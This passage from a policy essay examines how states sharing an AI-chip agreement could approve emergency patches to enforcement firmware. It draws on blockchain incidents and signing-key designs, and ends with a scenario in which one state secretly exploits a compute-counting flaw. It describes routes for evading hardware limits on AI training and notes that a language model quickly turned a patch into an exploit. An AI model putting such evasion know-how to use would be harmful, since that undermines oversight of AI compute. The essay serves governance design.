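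A member could therefore find a flaw in the baseline and keep it for years with little fear of a patch. The baseline should be very short, engineers should prove its code correct, and the members should settle it last, after the main firmware has been in use for some time. They could also make it expire after ten years, which would weaken the promise to owners but limit how long a mistake could last. Petrie and Aarne add that it is hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, because a generous one leaves little to govern and a very strict one gives owners almost no protection. They also think the baseline would be very hard to build into early devices.

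Members could also try to limit what later updates may do. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise rule against updates that favour particular states. They think a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, is more feasible. The members could create one just by never forcing anyone to update, since owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom. They could start with a ban on all large workloads, perhaps after a serious accident, and add exceptions as they learned which workloads were safe.

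The ratchet protects owners from abusive rules, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it also prevents the members from forcing anyone to fix a security flaw. The ratchet does the opposite of a tighten-only emergency power, and a system can't apply both to the same code. The members could apply the ratchet to the list of approved workloads, which is data, and keep the power to force updates to the program that reads it.

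### Different thresholds for different changes

None of the three positions works well for every emergency, but their differences matter less if the members set a separate threshold for each kind of change. The figures here are illustrative and assume seven approvers.

| Change | Signatures needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a limit, add a second check, or shorten new licences | 3 | 14 days, then 5 signatures to continue |
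| Extend the current firmware | 4 | 30 days at a time |
| Replace flawed code | 5 | Until the approvers replace it |
| Raise a limit, or change the baseline, the approvers or the thresholds | 7 | Until the approvers change it |

Three approvers could act within hours, but only to impose restrictions. One approver's refusal could not stop the chips or block a repair, and no group could take permanent control without everyone's signature.

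The weak point is the third row. Five approvers who can replace the code can in practice also loosen a rule, because the device cannot determine what the new code does. The protected list of approvers limits how long such abuse could last, and anyone could see it in the published source code. A state with fewer than two reliable allies would still have to trust its rivals more than under unanimity. Some major powers would probably refuse this arrangement but might accept a six-signature requirement, which would reduce the chance of a timely repair from 97 to 85 per cent.

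### Who decides that there is an emergency

Emergency rules can fail if one party alone decides whether an emergency exists. Elem and Talmon take the question of how to establish an emergency from constitutional law scholars, who disagree about whether a fixed test can detect one or an institution has to declare it.

Enforcement software allows an unusually good fixed test for an emergency, which is whether a demonstration program gets past the limits. A joint bounty would demand the same program from people who report flaws. If the program works, no government needs to judge whether there is an emergency. Sometimes there will be no program to run, for instance when the only evidence is that a rival's chips seem to be escaping the limits by an unknown method. A group of approvers would have to declare those emergencies, and it should not be the group that writes the patch.

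A state that has kept a flaw secret could also abuse a fixed test. After freeing its own chips from the software, it could report the flaw at the start of a military crisis, when its rivals most need theirs. The demonstration would work and the pause would be valid under the rules, while the reporting state's chips would keep running. Inspecting that state would discourage this, but it could report anonymously through a bounty fund that doesn't ask finders who they are.

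Pauses also tend to outlast their causes. Elem and Talmon mention Israel, which has repeatedly renewed a general state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it. The treaty draft's emergency clause does not expressly prevent a Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. The members could require more signatures for each renewal, or forbid renewal for a time.

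*Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes the second method for programs that manage digital tokens. Any trustee can freeze the program, but it unfreezes automatically after a deadline and nobody can freeze it again for a set period. With a three-day limit and a 30-day gap, even a malicious trustee could stop the chips for no more than about 9 per cent of the time. However, an attacker could provoke a false alarm, wait for the pause to end, and strike during the gap, when nobody could order another. Allowing a second pause during the gap if five approvers signed it would mostly prevent this.

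The members would also have to decide in advance what happens if a pause ends before the repair is ready. If the chips restarted automatically, they would run with a flaw that several governments know about, but if they waited for signatures, a few approvers could keep them off for as long as they wanted. Large training runs can wait, so they could stay paused until the approvers signed a repair. Hospitals and power grids that rely on finished models cannot wait as long, so the chips running those models should restart automatically.

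## What emergency patching in other shared systems shows

Most of the evidence on emergency approval comes from blockchains. Many separate operators run the same blockchain software, changes need some form of joint consent, and the dates are usually public. But a blockchain operator normally wants the patch because a flaw may let a thief take its money, while the owner of an AI chip may not want it.

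### A voting delay that held up the repair

On 29 September 2021, an update to the lending system Compound took effect. Holders of its voting token, COMP, had approved it by 729,781 votes to none. A mistake in the update let some users claim far more COMP than the system owed them. Robert Leshner, whose company first built Compound, said there were no controls to switch off the payments and that any change needed a seven-day process, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. A small group can pause four of Compound's functions, but it could not stop these payments.

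Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explained that the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) records that within hours somebody proposed suspending the payments, and most votes were in favour. The proposer withdrew the idea on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' programs that relied on claiming COMP. The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update.

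Leshner had estimated the worst case at 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million. Users wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP and had returned 163,000 by mid-October. The total exceeded his estimate because, during the wait, someone triggered a routine transfer that refilled the payment fund from a reserve.

Giving every voter a veto would not have stopped the faulty update, since nobody voted against it. A pause would have helped only if its designers had foreseen which function would fail. For AI chips, defining a pause by its effect, such as stopping every training run above a certain size, would be safer than listing the functions that approvers may switch off.

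### An emergency vote won with borrowed money

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, lost its users' money because its emergency process for approving changes was too fast. According to *Hack Analysis*, which gmhacker.eth wrote for the bug-bounty company Immunefi, an ordinary proposal took effect only after voting had closed. In an emergency, a two-thirds majority could put a proposal into effect once it was a day old, with no delay after the vote.

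In Beanstalk, votes depended on how much money a user had deposited. On 17 April 2022 an attacker borrowed more than $1 billion for a single transaction and deposited it. The attacker then used the resulting majority to pass a proposal, filed the day before, that handed over Beanstalk's funds. The theft came to about $77 million, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). The developers then switched off voting, and a group of named signers later took over.

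If changes need signatures from a fixed list of states, nobody can borrow a signature for a few seconds, but a government could be bribed or threatened into signing. A delay between approval and the change taking effect would give the other members time to object. It would also slow legitimate repairs, so it makes most sense for changes that loosen a rule or touch the code that guards model weights.

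### Councils that act first

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has an elected Security Council of 12. Any nine members can change the network's software immediately, while ordinary changes take at least 42 days. Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* reserves this power for "a true security emergency" and requires the council to publish a full report afterwards. Token holders can vote to abolish the council. Four refusals block an action, and the rules recommend that no organisation hold more than three seats. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* asks members to spread across time zones, stay reachable and take part in drills.

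In May 2026 the council repaired a flaw in the update system. An attacker could have kept upgrades that token holders had approved from taking effect until the council restored the connection. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), members heard of the flaw at 00:24 British time on 22 May. The repair was ready to sign at 18:10 on 24 May, and they had signed it by 18:50. Signing took 40 minutes out of more than 66 hours, so requiring fewer signatures would have saved almost no time. The council had some time to work because there was no known attack, and any attempt would have waited seven days in a queue. Its repair blocked one specific request and left the full fix for a later release.

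The council had used its power more boldly a month earlier, after thieves took $292 million from a separate project called Kelp DAO. In its April notice, the Arbitrum Security Council reported that it had replaced a core program with a version that could act in the name of any account, moved 30,766 of the stolen coins to a frozen address, and put the old program back. The notice dates this to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but it must have happened on 20 April, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on 21 April.

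Releasing the coins requires a vote of the token holders. Most of the forum replies were supportive, but several people asked what would stop the council from doing the same in a less clear case. The constitution's example of an emergency is a critical flaw in the network, but here the council was recovering money stolen from one of the network's users. An emergency council for AI chips could also interpret its powers too broadly, for instance by using a patch to punish a member it suspected of cheating.

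ZKsync, a network similar to Arbitrum, used its emergency route five times between January and August 2026, including three times within 22 days. No attack was known to be under way in any of these cases. According to the ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026), an ordinary vote would have required the organisers to publish each patch and its purpose in advance. The council has also decided not to publish technical reports on the flaws because it thinks they would create more risk, so voters can't check whether the emergencies were real. Before the first emergency, members of an AI agreement should set a date for publishing such reports.

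The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, has tried a narrower power. ENS DAO's *Security Council* describes a group that can cancel harmful proposals but cannot propose or amend anything. According to the ENS DAO documents, an attacker who captured the group could still cancel every proposal, including one to remove the group. After two years, anyone may revoke the group's power to cancel.

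### Patches installed before the public knows

Solana is a blockchain whose operators, called validators, vote in proportion to their stake, the coins pledged to them. It can keep running through an attack if validators with two-thirds of the stake have a patched version. In August 2024 its engineers sent out a patch privately and announced it only after validators with 70 per cent of the stake had installed it. Lightspeed's *SOL patch* reported that one engineer told a critic "you don't patch shit like this in public". A validator explained that the patch made the flaw obvious.

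The engineers did the same in April 2025, when a researcher reported a flaw that could have let an attacker create unlimited amounts of certain tokens. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) gives the times:

- 16 April: the report arrives with a working demonstration, and three security firms are brought in to review the patch
- 17 April, about 18:00 UTC: staff begin contacting validators directly
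- 17 April, about 23:00: engineers find that another part of the code needs a similar patch
- 18 April, about 20:00: validators with more than two-thirds of the stake have installed the patch
- 18 April, 21:01: the public announcement

For 26 hours, a growing number of validators held code that revealed how to forge money, and no one is known to have used it. But the validators would have lost heavily if the currency had collapsed, whereas a state with an exploit for its own AI chips might gain from using it. The validators also had to check that an urgent private message asking them to install code was genuine, which they did by comparing it with a hash the organisers had published, according to Blockworks' *Solana says zero-knowledge proofs were root of mid-April bug*.

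On 10 June another researcher reported a similar flaw in the same program, which had already been through an audit and two patches. The engineers wrote a third patch but chose not to rely on it. According to the Solana Foundation's second account, a group of signers switched off the affected feature on 11 June, and the whole program went out of service on 19 June to await further audits. Switching off the feature caused little disruption because hardly anybody used it yet.

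Private requests to named people seem to have worked better than a public appeal. In January 2026 Anza, the company that maintains Solana's main software, recommended an upgrade to fix two critical flaws reported the month before (*January 2026*, 2026). A day after Solana called the upgrade urgent, validators with only 18 per cent of the stake had installed it, according to the trading platform MEXC. New rules for allocating stake require validators to run approved versions. This is a milder form of an expiring licence, since validators who lag behind lose business but can keep running.

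### Halting first

In August 2026, validators halted the XRPL EVM sidechain, a small blockchain, in an emergency. Only 17 approved validators ran the network, so their position was closer to that of states sharing an AI agreement. *Preventive Response to Cosmos EVM incident* (Carrera, 2026) describes the halt. Carrera is chief technology officer of the company that coordinated the response.

On 12 August the makers of a shared software component privately warned the networks that used it about a flaw. No public fix existed yet, but they suggested switching off one function in the meantime. All 16 validators who voted approved the change, which passed about 70 hours after the warning.

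Attackers then began exploiting a different flaw in the same component on other networks. The component's makers published a fix on 21 August. The next day an attacker created almost three billion coins in a single transaction on a network that was still vulnerable. That evening the makers advised every unpatched network to halt.

| Time since the advice to halt | Event on the XRPL EVM sidechain |
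|---|---|
| About 5 hours | The company reads the advice overnight and calls the validators |
| About 5¼ hours | Six of the 17 have stopped, which is enough to halt the network |
| About 9½ hours | Patched software is ready |
| About 19½ hours | The network restarts |

The halt lasted 14 hours and 17 minutes. A third of the validators can stop this network, but restarting it takes about two-thirds. Members of an AI agreement might want the same imbalance, because a large enough group of worried members could then act quickly. The drawback is that some halts may be unnecessary, as this one turned out to be. The company's analysis had already found that the flaw could not affect its software, a finding later confirmed against the attack on the other network. The network was halted anyway because the earlier flaw was still secret and the company's engineers could not be sure they had considered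 everything.

Zcash, a digital currency for private payments, suspended one kind of payment while its developers fixed a flaw. A researcher found the flaw on 29 May 2026 in Orchard, the part of the system that handles Zcash's newest kind of private payment. The developers' account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, explains that an ordinary patch was not enough because the fix changed rules that all operators must apply together. The developers began contacting miners and exchanges privately on 31 May. The network stopped accepting Orchard payments on 2 June and accepted them again on 3 June under corrected rules.

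The developers switched off the feature first, partly to keep the flaw secret. A founder of one of the development groups wrote that this reduced the danger "without revealing the full scope of the issue", in a post quoted by The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*. The Zcash Foundation explained that an early direct patch would have exposed the flaw to anyone who read the patch, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Zcash emergency upgrade fixes critical bug as ZEC eyes 610 breakout* (2026).

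The flaw had existed since May 2022. ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, noted that because the payments are private, nobody can clearly prove whether anyone used it in those four years. Members of an AI agreement could have the same doubt after a patch, since an exploited guarantee processor may have kept false logs.

### When a patch cancels an approval

Governments often require an independent laboratory to test security products before buying them. The approval covers the exact version tested, so a patch can void it.

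Under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic components in federal systems, a changed component loses its validated status until the validation programme accepts the change. A full validation has often taken more than a year, so an agency could have to choose between an approved component with a known flaw and a repaired one without approval. Fixes for flaws listed in the public catalogue can take a faster route, in which the laboratory tests mainly the parts the fix affects. Since 2025, FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, has allowed providers to use updated versions of a validated component before the new validation arrives.

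The EU's certification scheme, EUCC, which is based on an international testing standard called the Common Criteria, lets a manufacturer have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. If a confirmed flaw critically affects the product's security, the manufacturer may release a patch made under that procedure while the laboratory is still evaluating the patch, as long as it submits the patch within five working days. For a minor change agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews the patch and the certificate is updated. If the patch affects only parts outside the evaluated product, a report is enough and the certificate stays the same.

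An emergency council for AI chips could work in a similar way. Before any emergency, its members would examine how the council writes, tests and signs patches, and they would then review each patch after its release. But a manufacturer that abuses the European procedure can lose its certificate, and the authority that withdraws it is not a rival of the manufacturer. A joint body would need laboratories from several blocs to fill that role.

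If devices share models only with chips that can prove they run an approved version, the first chips to install an emergency patch would be rejected. The signers would have to add the new version to the approved list before anyone installed it, and keep the old version on the list for a day or two so that owners who patch quickly could still work with those who patch slowly.

### Separate signing roles and replaceable keys

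A stolen signing key can do less damage if it has only one job. The Update Framework, the system for distributing software safely that puts expiry dates on its signed files, divides signing into four roles:

- the root role signs the list of keys that each role may use, and the number of signatures each needs
- the targets role signs the hash and size of each software file
- the snapshot role signs a list of the current versions, so that an attacker can't combine old and new parts
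- the timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest

The timestamp key has to stay online because it signs so often. A thief who takes it can keep users on an old version for a while but cannot make them accept forged software. The root keys can stay offline in separate places, since they are rarely needed. The targets role can also give another set of keys the right to sign only certain files.

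For enforcement software, the approvers would hold the root and targets roles, and the office that issues licences would hold the timestamp role. An emergency council could receive a delegated key valid only for signing an added check, and devices would reject anything else signed with that key. Devices could then enforce part of the limit that Arbitrum's members were asking for.

Keys also need replacing after a theft, a coup or a fire. In The Update Framework, a new root list is valid only if it has enough signatures under both the old list and the new one, so a device can follow the changes step by step from the list it left the factory with. Under this rule, if all seven approvers must sign any change to the list and one key is destroyed, nobody can ever change the list again, even to replace that key. If each approver has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing its key for good, the chance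 that at least one is lost within ten years is about 50 per cent. Each approver should therefore hold several keys, any few of which can produce its signature, so that an approver that lost one could still vote to replace it.

None of this helps against a bad patch that the right people have signed.

### How fast exploits follow a patch

Figures for how quickly attackers exploit a disclosed flaw differ because they measure different things. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports on a Google Threat Intelligence Group study of flaws from January 2025 to August 2026. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software, and a group of attackers exploited it within four days of public disclosure. Five more groups did so within a week. But attackers were seen using only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

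The Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks exploited flaws, measures the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to the first detected attack. *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) reports that this mean fell from almost two months in 2024 to 21.5 days in 2025 and minus eight hours on 23 July 2026, meaning that the first attack was detected, on average, eight hours before disclosure. Geenens works for Radware, which sells protection against attacks.

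The mean is negative because an attack before disclosure counts as a negative time, and more than four in five of the exploited flaws in the project's data were zero-days. The mean excludes flaws that attackers never used. The figure for the current year is also biased downwards, because a flaw disclosed in July and first attacked in December can't yet be included. RAND's researchers had to correct for a similar problem when they measured how long flaws stay secret.

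Google's counts point to a different pattern, with zero-days falling from more than 70 per cent of exploited flaws in 2025 to roughly 62 per cent in 2026. In eight months of 2026, Google counted 141 exploited flaws, including about 11 zero-days a month. Its researchers attribute most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public, and suggest that attackers may be using AI to study the patches.

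Analyst Himanshu Anand downloaded the changes in a set of security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and had a working exploit after 30 minutes with a language model. Experienced engineers used to need days to do this, The Decoder reported. This is one expert's account of one web tool, and an exploit for a hardened security processor would probably take longer.

For enforcement software, the time from patch to exploit matters more than the average across all flaws. Attackers ignore most ordinary flaws because they have thousands to choose from. A short firmware program has few flaws, and any owner who wants to escape the rules has a reason to use each one. If an exploit takes four days to build, an owner with a 30-day licence for the old version can still use the exploit for 26 days.

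### Reading a patch reveals the flaw

An approver that reads a patch to check for backdoors also learns what was wrong with the old version, so every approving government could have a working exploit before any chip is patched. Vendors of ordinary software avoid most of this problem by approving their own patches. But they still share details with partners before release, and the suspected leak from Microsoft's partner programme showed the risk of doing so.

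The blockchain teams told few people about a flaw until it was fixed. In February 2026 Scroll, another network that works with Ethereum, repaired a flaw in a private copy of its code, had one outside team review the repair, and published the change only after the upgrade (Scroll, 2026). Rival states would not accept being left out of such a small group.

Members could instead send their engineers to a joint site with no outside connections. The engineers would read the patch there, send out only a signature or a refusal, and stay until the patch was published. Two or three days of isolation is reasonable to ask of a few dozen people. An encrypted copy of the patch could already be on every chip, so that publishing one key would let willing owners install it within minutes. An unwilling owner could use the same key to read the patch and build an exploit, then run the old version until its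 licence expired.

Approvers may not need to read some emergency patches closely. If a patch is a second check that can only refuse work, the worst a malicious one can do is stop chips. Approvers could confirm that it is installed where it can only refuse work and will expire after 14 days, then sign it without seeing its code. The chips could run it in encrypted form, which would keep their owner from reading it as long as the enclosure held. This departs from the rule that all the code should be open, and an owner could still learn something by testing which workloads the check refuses. But it would block the exploit without giving every government a description of it.

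Hiding the repair among many unrelated changes would be a poor substitute because it would make honest review harder, and a language model can sort through the changes quickly.

### One incident under three approval rules

Suppose an agreement has seven approvers and 30-day licences. A flaw in the code that counts computation lets an owner train a model beyond the agreed ceiling. One of the seven, here called the hoarder, found the flaw a year ago and has been quietly using it. At hour 0 an outside researcher reports it to the joint body with a demonstration program, and by hour 3 a test on a device has confirmed it. Until then the six honest approvers are exposed to the hoarder, as they have been all year, and to anyone else the researcher has told. Engineers finish a patch at hour 36. These times are invented, but Solana and Arbitrum each needed between one and three days for an emergency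 patch.

| Step | Every approver signs | A council of three patches first | Emergency powers only tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | None | None | Hour 6: three approvers suspend large training runs and cut new licences to seven days |
| Review | From hour 36, by all seven | Hours 36 to 40, by the council | From hour 36, by all seven |
| Signature | Six by hour 60; the hoarder on day 10 | Hour 40 | Five by hour 108 |
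| Last old licence expires | Day 40 | Day 32 | Day 30 |
| Ratification or expiry | Not needed | Members vote by day 14 | Pause ends by day 14 unless five approvers renew it |

If every approver must sign, the honest members' exposure grows at hour 36. If Anand's 30 minutes is a good guide, seven governments could have an exploit by hour 37, when no chip has the repair. The hoarder asks for more tests and signs under pressure on day 10. Until then, the ceiling depends on each government keeping its word. If the hoarder had refused to sign, the flaw would have stayed open.

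Using the council shifts the risk to the four states that are not on it. At hour 40 they must start running code their engineers have not read, and if the council has hidden something harmful in it, they may not find out until they finish their own review. The patch is also public by then, so any owner with an old licence can study it and exploit the flaw until day 32. If the members refuse to ratify the patch on day 14, it stays in place until they agree on a replacement, and the council can't issue another.

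The power to tighten protects the agreement earliest, but the burden falls on honest owners. They install the restriction at hour 6 and stop their large training runs, while the hoarder keeps using licences it renewed just before the report. All seven governments can read the patch from hour 36, but five signatures are enough to approve it at hour 108, so the hoarder can't delay the repair. Paused owners can resume as soon as they install the patch. If the repair had taken longer than 14 days and five approvers hadn't renewed the pause, the pause would have ended with the flaw still open.

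Most of the remaining exposure comes from the length of the licences. With 30-day licences, the old version stays in use until day 40, 32 or 30, depending on the rule. If all licences lasted seven days, it would stay in use until about day 17, 9 or 12. These dates hold only because this flaw affects how computation is counted. If it had let the hoarder switch off the licence check, no expiry date would force an update on its chips.

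The hoarder already knows the flaw, so the patch reveals only that others have found it. The hoarder learns this at hour 6 if there is a pause, at hour 36 if it reviews the patch, or at hour 40 if the council publishes the patch. The joint body should therefore copy every member's attestation records, power readings and licence logs between hours 3 and 6, before it sends anyone the first notice.
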